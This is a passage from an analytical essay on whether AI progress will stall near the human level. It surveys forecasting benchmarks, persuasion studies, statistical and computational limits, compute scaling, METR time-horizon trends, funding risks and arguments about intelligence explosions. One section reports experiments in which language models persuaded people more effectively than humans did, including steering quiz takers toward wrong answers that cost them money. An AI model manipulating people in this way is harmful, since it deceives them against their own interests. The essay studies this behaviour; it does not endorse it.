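Football is a better candidate for a real floor on forecasting error. *LLM-SoccerArena* (2026) tested seven models on 104 matches. It used a version of the Brier score for three outcomes (home win, draw or away win), on which lower is better and giving each outcome a one-third chance scores 0.667. The models scored between 0.506 and 0.546. When the best one could search for news until two hours before kick-off, it scored 0.497, compared with 0.498 for the bookmakers' final odds. Averaging the models' forecasts hardly helped,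 because they mostly agreed. Forecasters who make good use of mostly the same information should get similar results. But they would also get similar results if they all overlooked the same thing, and 104 matches are too few to detect a small advantage.

The most direct reason to expect more progress is that AI can gather more information. The forecaster Robert de Neufville wrote in 2025 that language models couldn't compete with the best people on social and political questions. A year later he had changed his mind (de Neufville, *Tetlock Among the Machines*, 2026). He estimates that a model can do in half an hour the research that would take him a week. For one question, an AI agent read election results in Amharic from PDFs published by Ethiopia's election board. For another, it followed Vatican newsletters for news of the Pope's travel plans. De Neufville works with the company that built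 this agent, so he has a reason to judge it generously. But findings like these let a forecaster separate events that all looked 80% likely into some that are 95% likely and others that are 65% likely.

Narayanan and Kapoor's argument about speed is weaker because reading quickly can improve forecasts. A forecaster doesn't need to think quickly to answer a question about next month's election, but one who can read a thousand documents before answering will know more than one who can read twenty. That extra information lowers the minimum error a forecaster can achieve.

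Research still can't find everything. A voter who hasn't decided can't tell a pollster, or an AI, how they will vote. Good Judgment also gives an example where judgment mattered more than research. Before the US Federal Reserve's September 2025 meeting, Good Judgment's superforecasters kept their forecast of a rate cut at 100%, while the market stayed in the low 90s and an AI system went below 90% before catching up (Good Judgment). The superforecasters were right, but their advantage was small, because a 92% forecast for something that happens has a squared error of only 0.0064.

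Small improvements can still be worth a lot. Suppose a market charges 80 cents for a contract on any event, each contract pays a dollar if its event happens, and a forecaster can identify the half of the events that have a 95% chance. The forecaster's Brier score is only about 0.022 better than the market's, but contracts on those events return an average profit of almost 19%. A system close to the best achievable score can therefore become far richer than everyone else, even when researchers' scoring shows little room for improvement. Alexander met the founder of an AI forecasting company who said that his system had turned $35 into $2 million on a prediction market in seven months. The founder also said it couldn't do this again because it had already taken most of the easy money.

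### Persuasion

There must be a limit to persuasion, since some listeners will refuse to hand over their savings whatever anyone tells them, but nobody has measured that limit or can calculate it. The AI Futures Project argues that someone who had only ever seen their own village could not have predicted a speaker like Ronald Reagan, and that we may be in the same position now.

Two randomised experiments from 2025 found AI more persuasive than ordinary people. In one of them, *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of GPT-4*, Salvi and colleagues had 900 participants debate either another person or GPT-4. When GPT-4 received basic personal details about its opponent, such as age and politics, it was more persuasive than the human debaters in 64% of the comparisons where the two differed. Without those details, it had no significant advantage.

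*Large Language Models Are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Human Persuaders*, by Schoenegger and colleagues, reports an experiment in which people took a paid quiz while a persuader tried to steer them towards a right or a wrong answer. The persuader was either Claude 3.5 Sonnet or a person who could earn a bonus for succeeding. Among 1,242 participants, quiz takers followed the model about 68% of the time and the human persuaders about 60%. The model was also better at persuading people to choose wrong answers, which reduced their earnings.

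This refutes the idea that an ordinary person trying hard is already close to the limit. It doesn't refute Narayanan and Kapoor's claim, which was about trained humans, because neither experiment used professional salespeople, negotiators or con artists. It is also unclear what counts as acting against one's own interest. A quiz taker who believes a false answer loses money while trying to win it. Getting someone to do what they know will hurt them is a different task, and probably harder.

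Narayanan and Kapoor make a similar complaint about earlier tests at Google DeepMind. In some, participants only had to say whether they believed a claim, which had no consequences for them. In others, they gave up a £20 bonus to charity, but people often give to charity without any persuasion. A realistic test would ask people to do something dangerous or ruinous, and no ethics board would allow it. The persuasion half of the prediction may therefore stay untested long after the forecasting half is settled, and a lack of evidence that AI exceeds the best human persuaders will not be a good reason to believe in a cap.

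### Missing data

The economists Jeff Dominitz and Charles Manski argue that AI has no advantage over people when the data needed to answer a question are missing. Neither more computation nor more data of the same kind helps. They use an opinion poll as an example (Dominitz and Manski, *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*, 2025).

In May 2024, 54.4% of the people who answered a US election poll supported Donald Trump, but fewer than 1.4% of those contacted had answered. If r is the share who answered, a is Trump's support among them and b is his support among everyone else, his total support is

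r × a + (1 − r) × b

With r at about 1.3%, the first part is 0.007. The poll contains no information about b, which could be anywhere from 0 to 1, so Trump's total support could be anywhere from 0.7% to 99.4%. Contacting a thousand times as many people would not narrow this range if the same share answered.

Pollsters get a precise figure by assuming that people who don't answer are like similar people who do, which Dominitz and Manski find hard to believe. A weaker assumption would be that support in the two groups differs by at most 5 percentage points. Trump's total support would then be between 49.5% and 59.3%. That is much more useful, but it depends entirely on whether 5 points is the right limit, which the poll can't confirm. Every trial of a medical treatment has the same difficulty, because nobody can observe how a patient would have done on the other treatment. Random assignment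 solves it only if patients stick to their treatment and stay in the trial.

Dominitz and Manski see no sign that the current kind of AI will be better than people at choosing believable assumptions. They found that machine learning researchers usually fill in missing values by assuming they resemble the observed ones, the same shortcut pollsters take. They don't rule out that a future kind of AI will find a better approach.

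Dominitz and Manski's mathematics sets a hard limit on how far any person or AI can narrow the range of possible answers, given the same data and assumptions. But there is no reason to think that people have reached this limit. By Dominitz and Manski's account, most researchers claim far more certainty than their data allow, so an AI system that reported the full range would do better than them. The habits of machine learning researchers are also weak evidence about what a language model can do, since a model can read Manski's papers and apply his methods.

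People also get past the limit by finding different kinds of data. Dominitz and Manski suggest that pollsters could follow up with people who didn't respond and compare the results with the actual vote. They also suggest using government records when incomes are missing from a survey. An AI system might be better than people at finding and combining such sources, or worse if people don't let it see private records.

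Researchers disagree more fundamentally about whether there is a best way to choose assumptions. Genewein and colleagues describe an ideal learner called AIXI, which considers every computable explanation of what it has observed and gives simpler ones a higher starting probability. No other method makes smaller total prediction errors when averaged over all computable worlds, with simpler worlds weighted more heavily in the same way. AIXI cannot be built because no computer can carry out its calculations, but its weighting would give a machine a principled way to choose between explanations that fit the data equally well. Dominitz and Manski reject this preference for simplicity because they know of no serious reason to think simpler explanations are more likely to be true. If they are right, missing data can leave even an ideal reasoner without a single best answer. Neither view gives a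 reason to expect a limit at the human level in particular.

### Chaos

In a chaotic system, small errors in measuring the present grow into large errors about the future. If errors double every D days, a forecast stays useful for about

T = D × log₂(largest acceptable error / initial error)

Suppose errors double every two days and the initial measurements are a thousand times more accurate than the forecast needs to be. The forecast then lasts about 20 days. Its length has a soft cap, because each further thousandfold improvement in the measurements adds only about 20 days.

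There may even be a hard limit on how far ahead anyone can forecast the weather. The meteorologist Edward Lorenz suggested in 1969 that smaller disturbances in the atmosphere grow faster, so removing ever smaller errors would extend a forecast by less and less. If removing one layer of error adds two days, the next adds one day, the next half a day, and so on, the total gain never exceeds four days, however good the instruments become.

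A person looking at the sky can usefully predict tomorrow's weather, and computer models can usefully predict the weather for the week after next at best. The limit on weather forecasts is therefore well above unaided human ability but may be fairly close to what people achieve with computers. An AI system could plausibly beat every human forecaster at predicting rain ten days ahead, but it is very unlikely that one could predict rain for a particular afternoon next year. Economies and societies may also be partly chaotic, but nobody has a reliable estimate of how quickly forecasting errors grow in them, so we can't tell how close the best human forecasters are to the limit.

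### Problems that take too long to solve

Some problems are hard to solve even with complete information. One example is dividing a thousand guests between two rooms so that as many feuding pairs as possible are apart. Anyone can count the pairs that a given division separates, but there are more possible divisions than atoms in the observable universe.

Computer scientists call a method efficient if its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size, such as the square or cube. P is the class of yes-or-no problems that an efficient method can solve, and NP is the class whose "yes" answers an efficient method can check. A problem is NP-hard if an efficient method for it would give efficient methods for everything in NP. Almost all experts believe that P and NP differ, but no one has proved it. If they do, no efficient method can solve every case of an NP-hard problem,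 whether a person or an AI system designed it.

Guests can settle for a good division instead of the best one. Flipping a coin to assign each guest to one of two groups separates half of the feuding pairs on average. In the 1990s, Michel Goemans and David Williamson found an efficient method that separates, on average, at least 87.8% as many pairs as the best division does. Nobody improved on that guarantee in the following decades. In the 2000s, researchers showed that achieving a better one is NP-hard if the Unique Games Conjecture is true.

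The conjecture concerns puzzles in which each item gets a colour and each rule links two items, so that choosing one item's colour determines the other's. If some colouring satisfies every rule, you can find it easily by trying each colour for one item and following the rules from there. The conjecture is that, with enough colours, it is NP-hard to tell a puzzle where nearly all the rules can hold at once from one where hardly any can.

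OpenAI released an AI-generated proof of the conjecture on October 6, 2026, along with a version that a computer can check. Scott Aaronson's *The Mathocalypse* (2026) quotes the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, as saying that the proof introduces a completely new construction. If P differs from NP, the result means that no person or AI system, including the one that found the proof, will ever have an efficient method that guarantees 88% of the best division for every guest list.

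This is a real case of people reaching a hard cap. Goemans and Williamson reached it about thirty years before anyone could prove it, and AI can only match them on this narrow task. People reached the cap because researchers set out to find the best guarantee and the problem was simple enough for them to succeed. But the cap applies to guarantees, which have to cover the worst possible guest list. Genewein and colleagues note that in practice, methods often do far better than such worst-case limits suggest. An AI system could find better divisions than existing programs for nearly every real guest list, and a person without a computer would do much worse than either.

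Limits that experts believe in but have not proved are less reliable. Many results in computer science rest on the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which holds that the time needed to solve certain logic puzzles grows exponentially with their size in the worst case. Genewein and colleagues report that AI systems have produced candidate refutations of it. If one is correct, some problems are easier than researchers assumed, though P and NP could still differ.

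### Questions that no method can settle

Logic sets limits that hold no matter how much time a solver has. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can determine, for every program, whether it will stop or run forever. Kurt Gödel had proved a few years earlier that any consistent set of axioms rich enough for arithmetic, and simple enough for a computer to list, leaves some true statements unprovable.

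The busy beaver problem gives an idea of where this limit lies. It asks for the longest time that a simple program with n internal states can run before stopping. In 2024, an online group of mathematicians and amateurs proved that the answer for five states is 47,176,870 steps. Five is the most states people have solved, and it took decades and a computer-checked proof. The standard axioms of mathematics, if they are consistent, can't settle the answer for 745 states, so they stop being enough somewhere between 6 and 745 states. The limit could be just beyond what people have done, but nobody has shown that it is.

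The physicist Roger Penrose has argued that human mathematicians can see truths that no computer could prove, perhaps because the brain uses physics that computers can't simulate. If he were right, we would have reason to expect AI to stay below the best humans at some kinds of mathematics. Most researchers reject the argument, because people also make mistakes and can't be sure their own reasoning is consistent. Even if Penrose were right, machines can prove some theorems that leading experts had worked on for years, as the proof of the Unique Games Conjecture shows.

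## Computing power: how much more is possible and what it buys

Even when a task can be done much better than the best humans do it, a system needs enough computing power to do so. The human brain has a fixed amount. It runs on about 20 watts, as much as a dim light bulb, and it can't outgrow the skull. Its neurons rarely fire more than a few hundred times a second, and its fastest nerve fibres carry signals at about 100 metres a second. A modern chip runs through more than a billion cycles a second, and signals in an optical cable travel about two million times faster than in those fibres.

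### How much the brain computes

Nobody knows how much computation it would take to match a brain, because nobody knows how much of the detail inside a neuron matters. The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith compared several ways of estimating it in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, a 2020 report for the funder Open Philanthropy. One way counts the signals between neurons. The brain has roughly 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ connections. Each carries a signal between once every ten seconds and once a second, and each signal may take 1 to 100 operations to reproduce. Multiplying these gives 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ operations a second. Carlsmith thought it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ would be enough, and gave less than a 10% chance that a computer would need more than 10²¹.

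Nvidia's H100, an AI chip from 2022, performs about 10¹⁵ low-precision operations a second and draws 700 watts. If 10¹⁵ is the right figure for the brain, one chip matches it while using 35 times the power. If the right figure is 10²¹, matching it would take a million chips, which is now feasible. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity* (2026) estimates that in September the largest site, Colossus 2, had 946 megawatts for its computing equipment. That is as much power as 47 million brains use, and at the H100's efficiency it is enough for roughly 10²¹ operations a second.

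Carlsmith's figures assume the right software, which he thinks may be very hard to create. But given these figures, a shortage of computing power is unlikely to keep the best systems at the human level.

### Where hardware helps, and where the brain may still lead

Faster hardware helps AI in ways that it can't help a brain. Genewein and colleagues point out that a language model can already take in several books in seconds, while a person needs six or seven hours to read a single 100,000-word book. Models have also memorised large parts of the internet. If engineers double the speed of the hardware, the same system can do in one year the thinking that would have taken it two.

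More bandwidth may also have a drawback. Genewein and colleagues cite an argument by Neil Lawrence, a computer scientist, that people form deep general ideas because they communicate so slowly. People can say only a few words a second, so they have to compress what they know, whereas a machine that can transmit everything may never need to. Models trained on human text do seem to pick up human abstractions, though Genewein and colleagues are unsure whether this is enough. If it isn't, developers could try imposing an artificial bottleneck.

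The brain has a clearer advantage in energy efficiency, but this matters little in practice. At ten cents per kilowatt-hour, the electricity to run an H100 costs seven cents an hour, far less than an hour of most people's time.

The brain's lead in learning from little data is more serious. A child hears perhaps 100 million words by the age of 13, whereas Meta trained its Llama 3 models on about 15 trillion tokens, 150,000 times as many. This comparison overstates the brain's advantage, since a child also learns from sight and touch and is born with a brain already shaped by evolution. The lead also matters less because a developer can train a model once and then copy it. But where data are scarce, as with a new disease that has affected forty people, a system that needs many examples could remain worse than the best doctors for that reason alone.

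### What physics allows

In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer showed that erasing one bit of information releases at least a certain amount of heat:

E = k × T × ln 2

Here k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin, and T is the temperature in kelvins. At room temperature, about 300 kelvins, the minimum is 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules.

A machine running on the brain's 20 watts could therefore erase up to 7 × 10²¹ bits a second. If each operation erases a thousand bits, the machine could perform up to 7 × 10¹⁸ operations a second, about 7,000 times Carlsmith's middle figure for the brain. On the same assumption, an H100 uses about 240,000 times the minimum energy, so engineers could double its efficiency almost 18 times before reaching Landauer's limit. Practical problems may stop them long before that, but a data centre can also use far more than 20 watts.

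Other physical limits are just as far from the human level. Bremermann's limit allows a kilogram of matter to process at most about 10⁵⁰ bits a second. The speed of light limits how large a machine can be if its parts have to work closely together, but a signal in an optical cable crosses a kilometre-wide data centre in 5 millionths of a second. A nerve impulse takes 200 times as long to cross ten centimetres of brain.

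Genewein and colleagues stress that these limits prevent AI from being all-knowing or all-powerful, but rarely show whether a particular achievement, such as stopping ageing, is possible. The limits cannot be exceeded, but none of them explains why AI capabilities would stop near the human range.

### What ten times the compute buys

Expense could limit computing power well before physics does, because each improvement in prediction costs much more than the last. A model's reducible error, the part of its loss that a better model could eliminate, is proportional to C^(−α), where C is the computation used in training and α is a constant.

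If α is 0.05, ten times the computation multiplies the reducible error by 10^(−0.05), or 0.89, so the error falls by about 11%. That is close to the exponent of 0.057 that Gundlach and colleagues quote from an influential 2020 study. In their own formula they use 0.155, from later work, and the difference is large:

| | α = 0.05 | α = 0.155 |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in reducible error from 10 times the compute | 11% | 30% |
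| Fall in reducible error from 1,000 times the compute | 29% | 66% |
| Compute needed to halve the reducible error | about 1,000,000 times | 87 times |

With effective compute growing tenfold a year, the reducible error would halve in about six years at the lower exponent and about two years at the higher one.

The apparent soft cap is on how well a model predicts text, and better prediction translates very unevenly into useful ability. Suppose one token in 100,000 is the answer to a sum, and a model learns enough arithmetic to raise the probability it gives the right answer from 1% to 99%. Its prediction error, or loss, on those tokens falls from 4.6 to almost nothing, but its average loss across all tokens falls by less than 0.00005. A model can also lower its loss without becoming much more useful, for example by learning how web pages format their menus.

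How much extra computation helps also depends on the method. Genewein and colleagues note that giving a brute-force search more computation fails on almost every realistic problem, and that breakthroughs come from searching more efficiently. A typical chess position has about 35 legal moves. A program that examined all of them would need 35 times the computation to look one move further ahead, so a tenfold increase wouldn't be enough. If the program could always pick out the two moves worth examining, the same increase would let it look three moves further.

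### Whether all models end up about equal

Gundlach and colleagues draw a different conclusion from diminishing returns. They expect "meek" models, those trained on small budgets, to catch up with the best ones.

Their calculation compares a developer who always spends $1,000 on training with one who starts at $1,000 and spends 3.57 times as much each year. Cheaper hardware and better algorithms multiply the effective compute both get per dollar by about 3.9 every year. With the exponent of 0.155, the richer developer's lead in loss grows to about 0.20 after three years and then shrinks. After ten years it is about 0.09, although the richer developer is spending over $300 million on a single model. With the older exponent of 0.057, the lead would grow for almost ten years before shrinking.

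The two models converge because both approach the distribution of human text. Predicting that text takes a limited number of abilities, and the ones still missing are increasingly rare. But a nearly perfect predictor of text could still be far above the human level, so convergence would make AI ability cheap and widespread but would be little evidence of how high it could go.

Gundlach and colleagues themselves name several exceptions, including reinforcement learning, AI-generated data, and competition, where a tiny advantage can decide who wins, as in a running race. Long tasks also preserve a lead. On a hundred-step task, lowering the success rate per step from 99% to 98% cuts the chance of finishing from 37% to 13%.

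Their evidence is mixed too. Models that are cheap to use had been catching up quickly with the best ones, but in their comparison by model size, the gap seemed to stay the same or grow.

### How long a task AI can finish

To see whether progress is flattening, we need a measure of ability that doesn't run out at 100%. The most widely used one comes from METR, the evaluation group that investigated the Hugging Face break-in. It times skilled professionals on tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, then has AI systems attempt the same tasks. If a task takes a person time t, METR models a system's chance p of completing it as

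log(p / (1 − p)) = a − b × log₂(t)

where a and b are numbers fitted to the system's results. The chance is 50% when t = 2^(a/b), which METR calls the system's 50% time horizon. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives GPT-5, released in August 2025, a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. This describes how hard the tasks are, not how long the system works, since AI usually finishes several times faster than a person.

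From 2019 to 2025, the longest horizon doubled about every 196 days, according to METR (2026). Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reports a shorter doubling time in METR's fit for models since 2023, about 129 days, with a plausible range of 104 to 158.

METR's usual analysis treats the human time for each task as exactly known. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for errors in those times and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons themselves could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but if they are all wrong by the same factor, the growth rate stays the same and each milestone moves by only about five months. The check did not test whether METR used more skilled people for the harder tasks, which could make the growth rate wrong as well.

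*BRIDGE* (2026) instead estimated each task's difficulty from which models solved it, then converted difficulty into human time. It found a doubling time of about six months.

However, equal multiples on METR's scale are not always equal steps in difficulty. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and estimated from the data how difficulty rises with the time a task takes humans. It hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. This makes some of the progress after GPT-4, whose horizon was about 4 minutes, less impressive than it looked. But it can't explain the growth since 2025, which took place above 30 minutes, where difficulty rises fairly steadily.

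### The S-curve of February 2026

An S-curve, or logistic curve, rises exponentially at first, begins to slow at an inflection point, and levels off at a ceiling. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026) fitted one to METR's horizons for 15 leading models and estimated that the inflection point was June 6, 2025, eight months before the paper was published.

Ge and colleagues' curve had a much smaller average squared error than METR's exponential, 27 against 340. The comparison is unfair, as they acknowledge, because their method minimised exactly that error while METR's fitted the logarithms of the horizons. They offered the curve as evidence that forecasts of exponential growth were fragile and that the data also allowed for a plateau, not as a firm forecast.

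METR objects that the early part of an S-curve looks just like an exponential, so tiny differences in the data can produce very different estimates of the ceiling. For example, suppose two S-curves both start at a horizon of 1 hour and initially double at the same rate, but one has a ceiling of 100 hours and the other 1,000. After three doubling times they stand at about 7.5 and 7.9 hours, a difference too small for any existing measurement to detect.

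The February curve proved wrong almost at once. An S-curve reaches half its ceiling at its inflection point. If the curve passed through GPT-5's horizon two months after the inflection, its ceiling had to be less than twice that horizon, or no higher than about four and a half hours. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, by a METR researcher, reports that Claude Opus 4.5 already had a horizon of about five hours, and that forecasts made in mid-January for all of 2026 seemed much too conservative a month later. Later in February, METR added Claude Opus 4.6, whose horizon it now puts at about 12 hours.

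Ge and colleagues also proposed a model that multiplies two S-curves, one for the base model and one for the reasoning that developers add through further training. It put the first inflection in November 2024 and the second in June 2026, and its forecast diverged from METR's exponential in about July 2026. In November, METR published results from a new set of longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon is doubling every 3.6 months. At the earlier doubling time of 129 days, going from 12 hours to 40 would take about seven and a half months, so progress seems to have matched the trend or slightly exceeded it.

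That counts against a slowdown in the summer of 2026, but not against the idea behind the model. A long exponential can consist of several S-curves, each starting as the previous one levels off. On this view, growth lasts as long as new techniques keep arriving, and we can't use a fit to past data to predict when they will stop.

### What the long horizons leave out

The longest horizons are also the least certain. METR warned in May that its old tasks gave unreliable results above 16 hours. By January, METR (2026) had measured human times for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and estimated the rest. Metavert adds that reviewers rejected as illegitimate at least 16% of the apparent successes on tasks longer than eight hours. Counting such successes would inflate the longest horizons.

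METR's tasks are also cleaner than most work, as METR acknowledges. They are self-contained, and a computer can usually score them. Its November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added tasks that need judgment. In one, models had to design new tests of AI, and METR's staff found none of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

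Critics think progress on real work is much slower. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons extrapolated from METR's chart with figures OpenAI and Google have published about their own research work. For September 2026, the extrapolation gives a horizon of 26.7 hours at an 80% success rate. Naam calculates that this is 133 times OpenAI's figure and 177 times Google's, which would put the companies' own horizons at about 12 and 9 minutes. He adds that OpenAI's figure grew far more slowly than the extrapolation from June to October.

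The gap in level is less surprising than it sounds, since METR expects horizons for different kinds of work to differ by several orders of magnitude. The slower growth matters more, because it suggests that gains on clean tasks carry over only partly to messy ones. But four months is a short period, and some of the companies' tasks may be impossible, an objection Naam discusses. If a quarter of the hour-long tasks are impossible, no system can reach 80% on them.

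Broader measures show no sign of a plateau either. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that progress on an index combining many tests has been about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the preceding year and a half, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, according to Mowshowitz's summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026). METR saw no strong diminishing returns, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the reasoning. In an earlier analysis, Epoch AI found faster progress mainly in programming and mathematics, and cautioned that work with less checkable answers may not have sped up as much.

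### Tests that run out

Many reports of a plateau come from tests with a maximum score. Gains on these tests shrink near 100%, as they did in image recognition, even if the models are improving as fast as ever. Epoch AI points out that a good model and an extremely good one can both score 100%, and a bad model and a terrible one can both score zero. So a test can compare models only during the short time when their scores fall between those limits. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) finds that scores on leading tests often get close to the maximum within two years of the tests' release.

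Flawed questions can make scores level off below 100%. If 5% of the answers in the key are wrong, a perfect model scores about 95%. Someone looking only at the chart could mistake that for a limit on AI, and if human experts were graded with the same key, the limit would appear to lie at the human level.

Gundlach and colleagues accidentally produced a false ceiling when they fitted an S-curve to scores on MMLU, a large multiple-choice test of academic knowledge. The curve levelled off at 80% because no model in their data had scored higher, but OpenAI's o1 had scored over 90% the year before their paper came out.

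Time horizons have no maximum, but METR can measure them only up to a limit set by the length of its tasks. Without new tasks, its chart would have stopped being informative at about 16 hours in the spring of 2026. Longer tasks are expensive to make because someone has to spend a week or a month doing each one to establish how long it takes. If nobody pays for them, progress could seem to stop at the length of the longest tasks people have timed.

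### Chips, electricity and money

The supply of computing power is still growing quickly, though more slowly than before. Epoch AI's *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (2026) estimates that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from about sixfold in 2023. Over five years, sixfold annual growth would multiply sales by almost 8,000, and 2.5-fold growth by about 100. The capacity to run AI agents has grown faster, 4.6-fold in the year to mid-2026, largely because newer chips suit that work better. Epoch AI expects this growth to slow too (*Agentic inference capacity grew 4.6× in a year*, 2026).

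Money may run short before chips do. The Bank of England has warned that AI borrowing is adding to risks in the financial system (Reuters, *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges*, 2026). The largest cloud companies were on track to issue more than $300 billion of bonds in 2026, and the Bank called AI financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque". Financing is circular when, for example, a chip maker invests in an AI company that uses the money to buy the chip maker's products. Anthropic has about $895 billion of future spending commitments, equal to about 13 years of revenue at the rate of the third quarter of 2026, when it earned $17 billion (Fortune, *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, 2026). Investors have noticed, and an index of chip companies' shares lost a quarter of its value in October and November (24/7 Wall St.,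 *Chip Stocks Just Fell More Than 10% for a Second Straight Month*, 2026).

Even without a crash, spending can't keep growing at its recent pace for long. Genewein and colleagues estimate 2.5-fold yearly growth. At that rate, an industry that spent $500 billion in one year would spend about $120 trillion six years later, roughly the output of the world economy.

If investment stopped growing, progress would slow but need not stop. Genewein and colleagues estimate that better hardware and algorithms would still make a given AI task at least four times cheaper to run each year. At that rate, a task that costs $1 billion in computation today would cost about $250,000 in six years and less than $1,000 in ten. A severe slump could also slow the improvements in hardware and algorithms, since companies pay for them out of the same budgets.

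A shortage of computing power could therefore cause a long plateau, but the level of ability AI had reached by then would depend mostly on when the shortage came. A financial crisis in 2023 would have stopped AI at the level of GPT-4, and one in 2030 would stop it at whatever level developers had reached by then. Interest rates and electricity supply are unrelated to what the best human can do, so they give no reason to expect the plateau to fall near that level.

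Investors' decisions could link growth in computing power to human ability, because they depend on what AI is worth. If systems remained too unreliable to replace or greatly assist skilled workers, revenue would disappoint and investment would stop. But progress would then stop below the human level in most jobs. A system that could do those jobs as well as the best people, at a lower price, would bring in far more revenue, making it easier for developers to pay for the next one.

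## Whether AI-assisted research carries progress past the human level

A system that matched the best people at every intellectual task would also match them at designing AI. In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good considered a stronger case, an "ultraintelligent machine" that far surpasses every human at all intellectual activities. Designing machines is one of those activities, so this machine could design better machines than people can. Those machines could design still better ones, and Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion. If he was right, the human level matters to AI progress because progress speeds up around it.

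However, each machine in such a series can be better than the last without any of them being much better than the first. Suppose the second machine is 10% better than the first, the third is 5% better than the second, and each later improvement is half the previous one. No machine would ever be more than about 21% better than the first. Good's argument therefore needs a premise about the size of the improvements.

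The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, supplies one and sets out the argument in three steps:

1. There will be AI at least as intelligent as people.
2. If there is, there will soon be AI more intelligent than the most intelligent human.
3. If there is AI of that kind, there will soon be AI as far above the most intelligent human as that person is above a mouse.

He makes each step conditional on nothing preventing it, such as a disaster or a decision not to build the system.

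Chalmers supports the first step by arguing that evolution produced human intelligence through a blind process, so engineers should eventually be able to produce it too. He also argues that the brain is a machine, which a computer could in principle imitate in detail.

The second step requires people to build the first human-level system with an "extendible" method, meaning one they can improve to get more intelligent systems. Having children reliably produces human-level intelligence, but it isn't extendible, because parents can't improve the method to get geniuses. People who expect AI to stop near the human level have most reason to dispute this step, because a method that could only copy people might not extend either. But current methods have already taken AI past the best people at chess and at some kinds of mathematics, so they extend at least that far.

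The third step depends on what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, which is that gains in intelligence always bring proportionate gains in the ability to design intelligent systems. If so, a machine 10% more intelligent than its designer could design a successor 10% more intelligent than itself. After a hundred generations, the machines would be almost 14,000 times as intelligent as the first. Chalmers thought that denying this thesis was perhaps the most promising way to resist his argument. In his 2012 reply to commentators, he was mildly disappointed that none had concentrated on it.

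### Thorstad's objections

Chalmers supports the thesis by comparing Alan Turing with an average person. He argues that a fairly small difference in design ability allowed Turing to design a computer, while the average person designed nothing important. David Thorstad replies in *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024) that this example comes from a single moment in history, which was favourable because nobody had yet made the easy discoveries. He adds that many of Turing's contemporaries were more intelligent than Turing but much worse at designing intelligent systems, so intelligence and design ability differ.

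Thorstad also gives general reasons to doubt that AI progress will keep accelerating. He considers sustained acceleration an extraordinary claim that needs very good evidence, since rapid growth often slows. World population grew faster and faster for much of the twentieth century, and under a well-known model from 1960 it would have reached infinity by 2026. At the end of 2026 it is a little over eight billion. He also argues that one slow step can hold up a whole process, that the laws of physics eventually limit hardware, and that good ideas get harder to find. In the 1950s, a billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research produced more than forty approved drugs in the United States, but by the 2000s it produced less than one.

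His remaining objection is that performance grows much more slowly than computing power. In chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and the modelling of oil reservoirs, exponential growth in computing power has brought only linear gains. The number of transistors on the best chips rose about 33 million-fold between 1972 and 2022, but few people would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent.

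Whether progress is linear depends on the scale, however. Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, points out that a chess rating is the logarithm of a more basic measure of strength. Linear progress in rating points is therefore exponential progress in a player's odds against a given opponent, and it is unclear which scale better describes how good a player is.

Even linear progress would be enough to carry AI past the human level. Thorstad's list of five tasks includes chess, Go and protein folding, and machines have already surpassed the best humans at all three.

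Thorstad mainly disputes the claim that AI will keep accelerating until it is several orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. He is willing to grant, for the sake of argument, that AI may come close to human intelligence. He also accepts that ideas becoming harder to find may not seriously threaten research that takes us "a hop, skip or a jump beyond current knowledge". Such research might be enough to produce a system somewhat better than the best human in every field. AI could therefore end up well above the human range even if all five of his objections are sound.

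One reply to this kind of criticism, *What remains of the singularity hypothesis?*, concedes that the most extreme scenarios are highly improbable. It defends the more modest view that AI's work on AI could change the systems' capabilities quickly, and by enough to matter for safety. In *Rebooting the singularity*, the philosopher Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini and Tom Davidson, of the research group Forethought, defend the hypothesis more firmly. About half of their paper is empirical, which seems the right approach to the objection that ideas get harder to find, because AI research can get harder every year and still speed up if the number of AI researchers grows faster than the difficulty.

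### A model of the feedback loop

Economists have an equation for this race, which Charles Jones introduced in 1995 to describe the growth of ideas in general. Here A stands for software efficiency, the amount of useful work that AI software gets out of a fixed amount of computation:

growth rate of A = δ × R^λ × A^(−β)

R is research effort, such as the number of researchers, and δ is a constant that sets the overall speed. The exponent λ is at most 1 and accounts for duplicated effort. If λ is 0.5, four times as many researchers make progress only twice as fast. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 1, every doubling of A halves the growth rate that the same researchers can achieve.

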